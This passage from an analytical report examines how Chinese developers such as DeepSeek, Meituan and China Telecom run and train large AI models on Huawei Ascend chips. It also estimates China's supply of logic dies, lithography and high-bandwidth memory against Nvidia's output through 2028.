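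"Launch day" also understates how long the port took. DeepSeek had tested its communication method on Ascend chips before it published V4, so much of the work was done before the launch. AMD had a larger market share than Huawei and is based in the same country as Nvidia, yet its chips ran V4 badly at first. How soon a model runs well on a chip seems to depend less on the chip's popularity than on whether the chipmaker and the model's developer work together in advance.

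At first DeepSeek published the CUDA version of the kernel that overlaps communication and calculation, but not the Ascend version. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend support for six of its software projects, including TileLang, the matrix-multiplication library DeepGEMM, the attention library FlashMLA, and DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts on different chips. *Deepseek and Huawei partner to develop AI software* (Rao, 2026) reported the partnership the next day.

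Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the two companies' relationship as a trade. Huawei has chips and the low-level software for them but no frontier developer of its own to prove that they work, while DeepSeek has models and engineers but can't buy the compute it needs. DeepSeek writes its kernels in TileLang, whose compiler now produces code for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's platform by 2028, or even 2027. The cooperation may also extend to hardware. Two people familiar with the matter said that DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

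In October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the framework behind its commercial service, which runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. On December 1 it added the production code for Ascend. The code covers kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies use and modify it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

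Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reported that an analyst in the state-owned Global Times argued that small teams no longer have to start from scratch on Ascend. That is plausible for teams that want to run DeepSeek's models. But the December release supports only V4.1 Flash, a successor to V4-Flash, and, among Huawei's chips, only the Ascend 950. A team with a different model could reuse the general design and many of the kernels, but would have to write and check the rest.

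### DeepSeek's figures from live traffic

DeepSeek published two hours of operating data for V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950DT machines along with the code. The average request contained 98,440 input tokens. The median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at 137.9 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). These are good speeds for a commercial service, and the text arrives many times faster than people read.

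Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole input, and in decode they generate the answer one token at a time. DeepSeek's data give two very different prefill rates per card, 26,030 tokens per second and 929,600. The higher one includes tokens that the card did not have to process. In a long conversation, each new request repeats nearly everything that came before, so DeepSeek stores the intermediate results and loads them the next time. On average, 97.2% of input tokens were already in this cache and only 2.8% needed calculation. If a card can calculate 26,030 tokens per second and these make up 2.8% of the input, the total is

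26,030 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 929,600 tokens per second.

The headline rate is therefore about 36 times the uncached rate. That factor comes from users' habits and DeepSeek's storage system, not from the Ascend chip. With a 90% cache hit rate, the same card would handle only about 260,000 tokens per second.

The cache also keeps the wait short. An average request contains about 2,760 new tokens, which one card at full speed could process in roughly a tenth of a second. Without the cache, it would have to process all 98,440 tokens, which would take 3.8 seconds.

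The uncached rate is the right one for comparing chips. According to the commentary *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026), DeepSeek's table lists about 78,000 tokens per second for an Nvidia card, three times the Ascend figure. Estimated hourly revenue per card is 118 yuan for Ascend and 318 yuan for Nvidia. An Ascend card would therefore earn the same return on its cost if its total cost, including power and maintenance, were 37% of the Nvidia card's. DeepSeek has not published the Ascend card's total cost.

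大G看科技 concludes that software did not widen the gap between the two chips, because the revenue gap (2.7 times) is no larger than the speed gap (3 times). But the measured speeds already depend on the software. Separating the effect of the software from that of the hardware would require comparing each chip's measured speed with its theoretical peak. The data come from DeepSeek itself and cover one model on one type of machine. The revenue estimate also assumes that the cards run at 80% utilization.

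### From software to chip supply

DeepSeek's service is strong evidence that a Chinese developer can serve a leading model to many users without CUDA. Doing so took a close partnership with the chip's designer, and other developers can now copy part of the result. AI Proem's *Part 2* cautions that V4 on Huawei's chips does not show that CANN has caught up with CUDA or that Huawei can replace Nvidia in frontier training. V4 performed poorly at first on AMD's chips, which supports the point about CANN because it shows how much a platform's performance on one model depends on work done for that model.

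Porting a model also doesn't increase the supply of chips. In April DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would remain limited until Huawei shipped its large Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of the year, according to Chow and Chen. Shan and Patel found that the Ascend 950 comes in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei pairs weaker processors with weaker memory so that it can still use both. If an Ascend card does a third of an Nvidia card's work, DeepSeek needs three Ascend cards to replace each Nvidia card.

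Inference may still require a manageable number of chips. According to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, DeepSeek reported in October that a single cluster handled 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion per second. If nearly all of these were input tokens and the cache worked as well as it did in December, about 1,900 Ascend 950DT cards at full load could do the prefill. Decoding and peaks in demand would require more cards, but Huawei probably made hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips in 2025.

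The saving depends on storage, which DeepSeek can expand without buying accelerators. Its cache holds about 100 pebibytes (roughly 113 million gigabytes) and keeps data from chatbot conversations for up to seven days. Pre-training can't use a cache this way, because the weights keep changing and the chips have to process every token in full.

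## Training large models on Chinese chips

Training demands more of a chip than inference does. When a model answers a user, the chip does little arithmetic with each weight it reads, so memory speed often limits performance. In training, a cluster processes millions of tokens per step and calculates how every weight should change. The chips must exchange these changes, called gradients, before the next step, so one slow or broken machine can delay thousands of others. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times the inference work of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but eight to ten times the training work.

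Chinese developers moved onto domestic chips in roughly that order of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4 ran on Ascend chips on its launch day in April 2026, and in early June a group in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained V4 on them. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. On June 17, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote in the South China Morning Post that no top Chinese model was yet known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

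That same month Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, disclosed that it had trained a very large model, LongCat-2.0, entirely on domestic accelerators. China Telecom published an account of its Xing 4 models in the autumn. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that ByteDance has also confirmed that it pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. The change was slower than the announcements suggest, because a training run of LongCat's size takes at least a month and Meituan must have been preparing it well before June.

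### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute led the post-training project, with partners that included Huawei engineers. The team updated all 1.6 trillion weights of V4-Pro, which takes far more memory than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. Besides the weights, the chips must store gradients and optimizer states, which are running averages that the training method keeps for every weight.

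A Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, a figure that comes from the Shenzhen government (James, 2026). According to 凤凰网, the work took a month, and the model trained for more than 1,500 steps at a final speed of 27 seconds per step. At that speed, 1,500 steps would take about 11 hours, or roughly 470 accelerator-days (one chip working for one day).

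The team wanted to make V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, routing and allocating resources. This requires a model to turn a written problem into variables, constraints and a program that a solver can run. They first continued V4's pre-training on texts about the subject, mixed with general material, and then fine-tuned the model on just under 9,000 worked examples.

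Most of the engineering went into raising model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed used for calculations the model needs. The standard open-source recipe achieved 11.67%, and *SLAI T-Rex*, the team's technical report, gives 34.22% after the changes. Communication between chips had taken up 52% of the measured running time. Each 910C processor has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the recipe split each layer's matrices over four processors, which had to combine their partial results repeatedly. The team split the attention layers over two instead. It also moved the optimizer states to the servers' ordinary memory and loaded the next portion while the chip updated the current one.

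Very small operations also slowed training. A single training step launched more than 200,000 kernels, about 40,000 of which only converted numbers from one format to another. The team merged chains of these kernels so that intermediate results stayed on the chip. This cut the time per step for one function, which V4 uses in every layer, from 1.48 seconds to 0.17.

V4-Pro's average score on four operations-research tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The largest gain, from 43.9% to 61.9%, was on a test of whether the model's formulation has the same mathematical structure as the reference solution. The smaller V4-Flash went from 60.5% to 71.8% and overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, which scored 67.8%.

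The project shows that Ascend chips can run complete training steps on one of the largest open models at a respectable efficiency. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, where a cluster must sustain this for weeks. The project also did a more demanding kind of post-training than reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of post-training at leading developers. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating answers for other programs to score. Cunningham notes that this work needs similar hardware to inference, so it should move to Chinese chips more easily.

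### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, states that both training and deployment ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one type of work, and a superpod is a group of servers joined by very fast links. Pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days". Meituan never had an uncorrectable failure that forced it to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

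The card compares LongCat with American models of the time. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 78.9 | – | 73.8 | 70.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software changes) | 59.5 | 69.2 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 79.9 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
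| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 81.8 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 90.0 |

LongCat is level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on programming, except on Terminal-Bench, where it scores three points below GPT-5.5. It is well behind Opus 4.8 on programming, and behind all four American models on web research and science. Meituan measured LongCat's scores itself and took most of the others from their developers' reports, so differences of a few points mean little. Cunningham finds that LongCat ranks lower on third-party benchmarks, around Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

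Parts of LongCat's design suit chips with limited computing speed. The model has 135 billion weights in a table of common token sequences, which it looks up instead of calculating. Its attention mechanism selects a small part of a long text and reads it from memory in orderly blocks. According to Cunningham, Meituan also divided the training work among the chips in six ways and arranged the superpods' connections to raise throughput by about 30%.

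Meituan does not name the chip. Cunningham infers that it was Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The Ascend 910C would also fit that description if Meituan counts each of the chip's two processors as a separate accelerator. A 910C has 128 gigabytes in total, or 64 per processor. Some users do count the processors separately. *SLAI T-Rex*, for example, lists 64 gigabytes per 910C and 16 910Cs per server.

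The cluster's layout suggests that Meituan used 910Cs. Its superpods contain up to 48 servers, and 48 servers with eight complete 910Cs each would hold 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. If Meituan is counting each half of a 910C as an accelerator, its 50,000 accelerators would be only about 25,000 complete chips.

### How much computing LongCat took

A common rule puts the arithmetic of training at six operations per token for each weight the model uses. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and about four more are needed to work out how the weight should change. For LongCat this gives

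6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

Dividing by the number of accelerator-days, and by the 86,400 seconds in a day, gives the useful speed of each chip. "Millions" is vague, so the table shows results for several possible numbers of accelerator-days. The last column assumes a peak of about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the usual figure for the Ascend 910B. Each of the two processors in a 910C has a peak of about 375 trillion, and using that figure would make the percentages slightly lower.

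| Accelerator-days | Length of run on 50,000 chips | Useful operations per second, per chip | Share of a 910B's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 34 days | 69 trillion | 21% |
| 2 million | 40 days | 58 trillion | 18% |
| 3 million | 60 days | 39 trillion | 12% |
| 5 million | 100 days | 23 trillion | 7% |

The first row is Cunningham's central estimate. It uses the 30% utilization that Huawei reported for an earlier training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Cunningham also assumes that failures, restarts and delays left 40% to 75% of the time for productive work. Together these assumptions imply that the chips averaged 12% to 22% of peak speed and that the run took 1.6 to 3 million accelerator-days, so Meituan's account is plausible. The Shenzhen team's 34% is not directly comparable because it covers only steps that ran normally and leaves out lost time.

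The calculation leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text, and Meituan trained LongCat on hundreds of billions of tokens in contexts a million tokens long. It also leaves out the extra parts of the model that predict several tokens ahead, and any results the chips recalculated to save memory. All of these would mean that the chips did more arithmetic than the table shows. But if the 48 billion includes weights that the model only looks up, the true amount is lower. The estimate also excludes post-training and all the experiments before the final run.

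Even if the total is wrong by a factor of two or three, it is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's revoked order. Some Western commentators place Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at the frontier. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold, assuming Moonshot used as many tokens as Meituan.

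### China Telecom's Xing 4

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report by China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pre-training a model with 285 billion weights, 17 billion of them active per token, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen took part. The lab has released a smaller model, with 29 billion weights, that it trained entirely on Ascend chips using Huawei's MindSpore software instead of PyTorch.

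The team designed the larger model to suit the 910C's strengths. The chip is fast at multiplying matrices but slower at reading memory and at operations that handle numbers one by one, such as rescaling a layer's output. Every layer needs both, so a model with fewer, wider layers does more of its work as large matrix multiplications and repeats the slower operations less often.

The lab compared a version with 60 layers and experts 1,536 numbers wide to one with 45 layers and experts 2,048 wide. The two have about the same number of expert weights, since 60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048. The lab chose the version with 45 layers because it trained about 10% faster and also answered long prompts faster. That version may be less capable, since depth can matter for a model's abilities, but *TeleChat to Xing4* contains no benchmark scores for either version.

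A second change was to how the chips share the work. In pipeline training, each group of chips handles some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. With four groups and eight batches of data, the last group waits three turns for the first batch to arrive. The whole process takes eleven turns and each group works for eight of them, so each is idle 27% of the time.

The lab replaced the pipeline with hybrid sharding, in which all the chips work on the same layer at once. No chip has room for the whole model, so each chip in a superpod stores a slice of every layer. Just before using a layer, each chip collects the other slices over the superpod's fast links, and it discards them afterwards. Each superpod holds a complete copy of the model, so only gradients travel over the slower links between superpods.

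This cut the time per step on 1,024 chips from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, raising throughput by 14.5%. The gain was only 7.5% over a better-organised pipeline, which took 34.2 seconds. Further changes brought the step down to 24.5 seconds. For example, several chips had been repeating the same optimizer calculation, so the lab assigned each matrix to just one of them.

These steps used texts of 262,144 tokens, 16 at a time, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. The six-operations rule gives

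6 × 17 billion × 4.2 million ≈ 4.3 × 10^17 operations per step,

or about 17 trillion per second for each chip at the best step time. That looks poor beside LongCat's estimated 58 trillion. But with such long texts, most of the work is attention, which the rule ignores. In the lab's measurements of one layer, three attention operations took 73 of 115 milliseconds. Pre-training usually relies mainly on much shorter texts, so the figure says little about the efficiency of the whole run.

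Background programs slowed training more on larger clusters. They can interrupt each server's ordinary processor, which sends work to the accelerators. Reserving some processor cores for training raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192. With more machines, at least one is more likely to be late in any step, and all the others have to wait for it.

In late November, China Telecom livestreamed the cluster's status for three days. Chi and Xu report that it released Xing4.1-Preview, with the same 285 billion weights, in early December. The lab has not published the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate the total compute. The model needs about a third as much arithmetic per token as LongCat. The lab is now training models with more than a trillion weights on Ascend chips.

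### A shortage of chips

These projects show that Chinese developers can pre-train large models without Nvidia chips. It is less clear whether the strongest developers want to, or have enough Chinese chips to do so. According to a leaked transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's question-and-answer session with investors in July 2026, the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's current-generation chips.

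Cunningham, who analysed the transcript for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, considers a ratio of four to one reasonable for inference. At the training ratio of eight or ten to one, the same chips would replace only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days. At that rate, DeepSeek's 16,000 would need about 150 days and could not serve users during that time.

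Cunningham judges that Huawei's chips could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but there is no evidence that V4 was pre-trained on them. DeepSeek and Moonshot both appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Since no other leading developer has worked as closely with Huawei, DeepSeek's choice suggests that Huawei's chips may not yet be adequate for these runs. But a company with a working Nvidia cluster has good reason to keep using it, even if Chinese chips would be adequate.

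Yan Junjie, founder of the developer MiniMax, made a similar point in December. He gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the main constraint. MiniMax had redesigned the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its attention calculations. Chi and Xu reported the remark in the state-owned Global Times, in an otherwise celebratory article about domestic chips, so it is unlikely to be an exaggeration by critics of the Chinese industry. Because MiniMax has adapted M4 to Chinese chips, the shortage suggests that portable software had not solved the company's supply problem.

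China's other chipmakers add less to training than their sales suggest. Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and others sell accelerators with different software, number formats and interconnects, and Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across several of these brands. These chips help with pre-training mostly by handling a developer's experiments, fine-tuning and inference, which leaves a uniform Ascend cluster free for the main run.

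### The distance to the American frontier

By Meituan's own scores, LongCat roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, doing better in programming and worse in web research and science. Those two models came out in February 2026, four or five months before LongCat. The third-party results suggest a longer lag, perhaps up to a year, though the upper end is a guess. The comparison includes only publicly available models.

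The lag in training compute is much longer. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 operations, is 50 times its estimate for LongCat. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a fiftyfold increase takes 2.4 years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, almost a year before LongCat, so Meituan trained LongCat with roughly as much compute as frontier models had used more than three years earlier. The two estimates may not cover the same stages of training, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. Better algorithms, better data and sparse designs must have made up for most of the shortfall in compute.

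Slower chips explain only part of the fiftyfold difference. An Nvidia H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, three times as many as a 910B. If xAI used chips of that generation, the remaining factor of about 16 comes from the number of chips, the length of the run and how efficiently the chips worked. Meituan could have reduced that factor with more Ascend chips, if it had been able to get and pay for them.

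Chip speed could still account for much of the lag in ability. In Cunningham's model, 50,000 GB300s would finish a K3-sized training run in about five days, while the same number of Ascend 950DTs would take 49, a delay of about six weeks. But the final run may account for only a fifth of the computing used to develop a model, or even less. At one-fifth, doing all the computing on the same cluster would take about 245 days instead of 25. That delay of about seven months is longer than LongCat's lag according to Meituan's own figures.

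The actual delay is probably in between, since a developer can run its experiments on other chips at the same time. Hardware is therefore enough to explain a lag of several months, but these cases cannot show that it is the main cause. Meituan has less experience with frontier models than the American companies it compares itself with, and it might have lagged on Nvidia's chips too. A fair test would train the same model on both kinds of hardware with the same budget, but no company has published one.

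DeepSeek may soon have a cluster large enough that chip numbers no longer affect the comparison. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is ten times the allocation Liang described in July. If the chips worked together as efficiently as Cunningham assumes 50,000 would, they could pre-train a model of K3's size in about 15 days. Huawei must first obtain enough processors and memory to build the chips.

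## Factories, memory and lithography that all chip designers depend on

An accelerator is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. An interposer, a thin base with thousands of fine wires, connects the logic dies to the memory. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight HBM stacks.

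Google's, AMD's and Huawei's main accelerators share the same basic design of logic and memory, and factories need lithography machines to print both. A developer that switches to another designer's chip still depends on chip factories, memory makers and lithography suppliers. A government can restrict these suppliers without knowing which companies will be designing chips next year. Controls on these inputs therefore depend less on Nvidia's dominance than any other policy lever does, though they need the cooperation of allies.

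### Processors without EUV machines

The more transistors a factory can fit on a die, the more arithmetic the die can do. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia has chosen for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*. SMIC's N+3, the best Chinese process in mass production, fits 113 million and falls between the generations of technology labelled "7 nm" and "5 nm".

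SMIC gets this far with DUV machines, whose light is too coarse to print the finest lines in one exposure. It uses multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. Every extra exposure takes machine time, and a small misalignment can ruin the die. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be ready for the Ascend 970 in late 2028 and to raise density by only 20%. TSMC plans to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by then, so its density lead would stay at about two to one.

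The cost of a die also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's 7 nm yield below 50% and TSMC's at 90%. If a wafer cost the same at both companies, a working SMIC die would cost at least 1.8 times as much, before counting the extra exposures. The Chinese state helps cover the difference.

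Large dies suffer most, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur evenly across the wafer, a die k times as large has the smaller die's yield raised to the power k. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. An 800 mm² die would then have a yield of

0.70^(800/137) ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

The same assumption gives a yield of 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the newer 950. With the smaller die, Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. This probably explains why the 950 has a lower peak speed than the 910C, a step backwards that McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei's actual losses may be lower than these yields imply, since it can sell chips with defective cores switched off.

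### Ascend processors made in Taiwan

US rules prohibit Chinese companies from having foreign factories make advanced AI chips for them, but Huawei got some. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Reverse engineering then showed that the dies TSMC had made for Sophgo matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it followed the rules. Blablová and Rahman estimate that TSMC made over 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's intermediaries, while McGuire estimates nearly 3 million.

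Even 2 million dies would have been enough for all the Ascend chips that Huawei made from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, which have one logic die each, and 610,000 910Cs, which have two. These chips needed about 1.5 million dies, or 1.9 million if Huawei lost a fifth of them in packaging. McGuire suspects that TSMC made most, and perhaps all, of these dies. At least some of the memory was foreign too, since a teardown of a 910C found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix alongside logic from TSMC.

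The large training runs on Ascend chips are therefore better evidence of Chinese engineering ability than of Chinese manufacturing ability. If the 910Cs and related chips in those runs contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, the United States lost control of that compute because a foundry failed to identify its real customer. The Ascend 950 will be a better test of Chinese manufacturing, since Epoch AI expects it to rely much more on SMIC.

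### Lithography machines and their upkeep

SMIC makes its best chips with DUV machines, so the rules for selling and repairing those machines matter a great deal. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, US controls cover EUV and advanced DUV lithography, and advanced tools for depositing thin films, etching them and measuring the result. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

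Dutch and Japanese rules are looser. Both countries restrict sales of some tools, but they let their companies maintain machines already in Chinese factories, including models the companies can no longer sell there. This is a large gap because the machines need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at the factories to calibrate tools and replace parts.

Chinese toolmakers have come closest to the frontier in etching and deposition. ChinaTalk judges their tools to be at or near the standard required for advanced chips, though the tools may process fewer wafers per hour and China couldn't build enough of them quickly. China has no comparable substitute in lithography. A Shanghai company began producing DUV machines in 2026, but Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

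### High-bandwidth memory

The layers of each HBM stack are ordinary memory dies (DRAM). SK Hynix earned 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The United States tightened its controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024. HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200, may not be exported to China on its own, but the US government allows some sales of the H200 with that memory inside.

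Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they acquired about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks in the last months of 2024. A 910C uses eight such stacks, for a total of 128 gigabytes, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips if none were lost in packaging. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei now sells its accelerators with Huawei-branded memory. The Ascend 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of this memory and can read it at 4 terabytes per second. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) pointed out in late November that Huawei hasn't named the manufacturer. Epoch AI assumes that most of the memory comes from two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. If some of it is foreign, Huawei depends on imports even more than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

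The other version of the chip, the 950PR, does not use HBM. In photographs, its memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and Epoch AI thinks it resembles the low-power memory used in phones. The memory transfers 1.6 terabytes per second, half as fast as the 910C's. Huawei sells the chip for prefill, the phase of inference in which slow memory matters least.

CXMT is the Chinese company most likely to replace the foreign HBM stacks. In October 2026, two people familiar with its plans told Reuters that it would start limited production of HBM3E within two months. They put its yield at 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and one said its product performed more like the older HBM3. These figures, which Popa reports, mean that CXMT gets about a third as many usable stacks as SK Hynix from the same number of attempts.

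A fairly small difference in the quality of each layer can produce yields this far apart. Suppose a stack works only if all eight of its layers do, and each layer has the same independent chance of working. A 70% yield then requires each layer to work 95.6% of the time, and a 25% yield requires 84%. With twelve layers, the same rates would give yields of 58% and 12%. Taller stacks are therefore much harder for CXMT. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 950DTs in 2026 to use eight-layer stacks, which provide 96 gigabytes instead of 144.

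Later estimates of CXMT's yield differ. Morgan Stanley said on December 5 that mass production had begun in November at a yield of about 40%, while Nomura put the yield after final inspection at about 25%, according to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. The two banks may be measuring yield at different stages.

### The memory in Huawei's 2026 chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and matches each type to a source of memory. The last column below gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, counting a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as about three-quarters.

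| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 and less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Chinese HBM supports only about 14% of Huawei's total, and foreign HBM about 43%. The smuggling figure is the weakest because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and it calls the figure highly speculative.

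On these numbers, DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 chips would take half of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026. Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, also want CXMT's memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of that memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Each new Chinese designer has to share the same supply, so the number of Chinese chip brands is a poor guide to how much compute China can produce. The shortage already affects chip prices. Popa notes that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised theirs by 20–50% in September as memory became more expensive.

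### Huawei's output through 2028

Epoch AI bases its projection on memory because it expects HBM to limit Huawei's production during these years. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, subtracts losses in stacking and packaging, and allocates a share of the memory to Huawei. It then divides the usable memory by the amount per chip to get the number of chips, which it converts into H100-equivalents. It models Nvidia the same way, as a buyer of 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028.

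The gap between the two companies is then the product of two ratios, one for the quantity of usable HBM and one for the compute that each company's chips provide per gigabyte of it. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7 to about 9. Multiplying them gives

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would thus rise from 0.5% of Nvidia's output to 1%. (The earlier figure of almost 4% for 2026 includes foreign and non-HBM memory.) Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve faster, which offsets most of what Huawei gains relative to Nvidia from better memory supply.

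By the same figures, even massive smuggling would do little to help Huawei catch up. Its domestic HBM supply in 2028 would let it produce 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If it smuggled in another ten times that amount, it would have as much HBM as Nvidia but still produce only 11% as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that this much smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, at $15 per gigabyte. Smugglers would have to move nearly 13 times the entire 2024 stockpile in secret within a single year.

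The ratio of 9 is uncertain because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Early reports said 1 terabyte, but Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes because of the worldwide memory shortage. At 1 terabyte per chip, Nvidia could build only a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply, and the total gap would shrink to roughly 25. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the gap includes this possibility and stays above 20.

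For inference, memory speed is often a better measure than peak compute, and by that measure Epoch AI expects a gap of 71 in 2026 and 32 in 2028. Controls on inputs should therefore hold back Chinese training more than Chinese inference. The projection assumes that SMIC can make enough logic dies to go with the memory. If it can't, actual output will be lower than projected.

McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 with a different method, assuming numbers of finished chips and taking their speeds from the companies' published plans. Even in his aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power it produces falls from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

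But a single training run needs far less compute than Nvidia ships in a year. Under the assumptions used earlier for Horinger (16-bit numbers and 40% utilization), a cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents could repeat xAI's Grok 4 run in about 15 days. If frontier runs are that size in 2026 and grow fivefold a year, a 2028 run will be 25 times as large and would take the same cluster about a year. The chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM could therefore support many models of today's size, but barely one at the 2028 frontier.

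### Horinger as a physical measure

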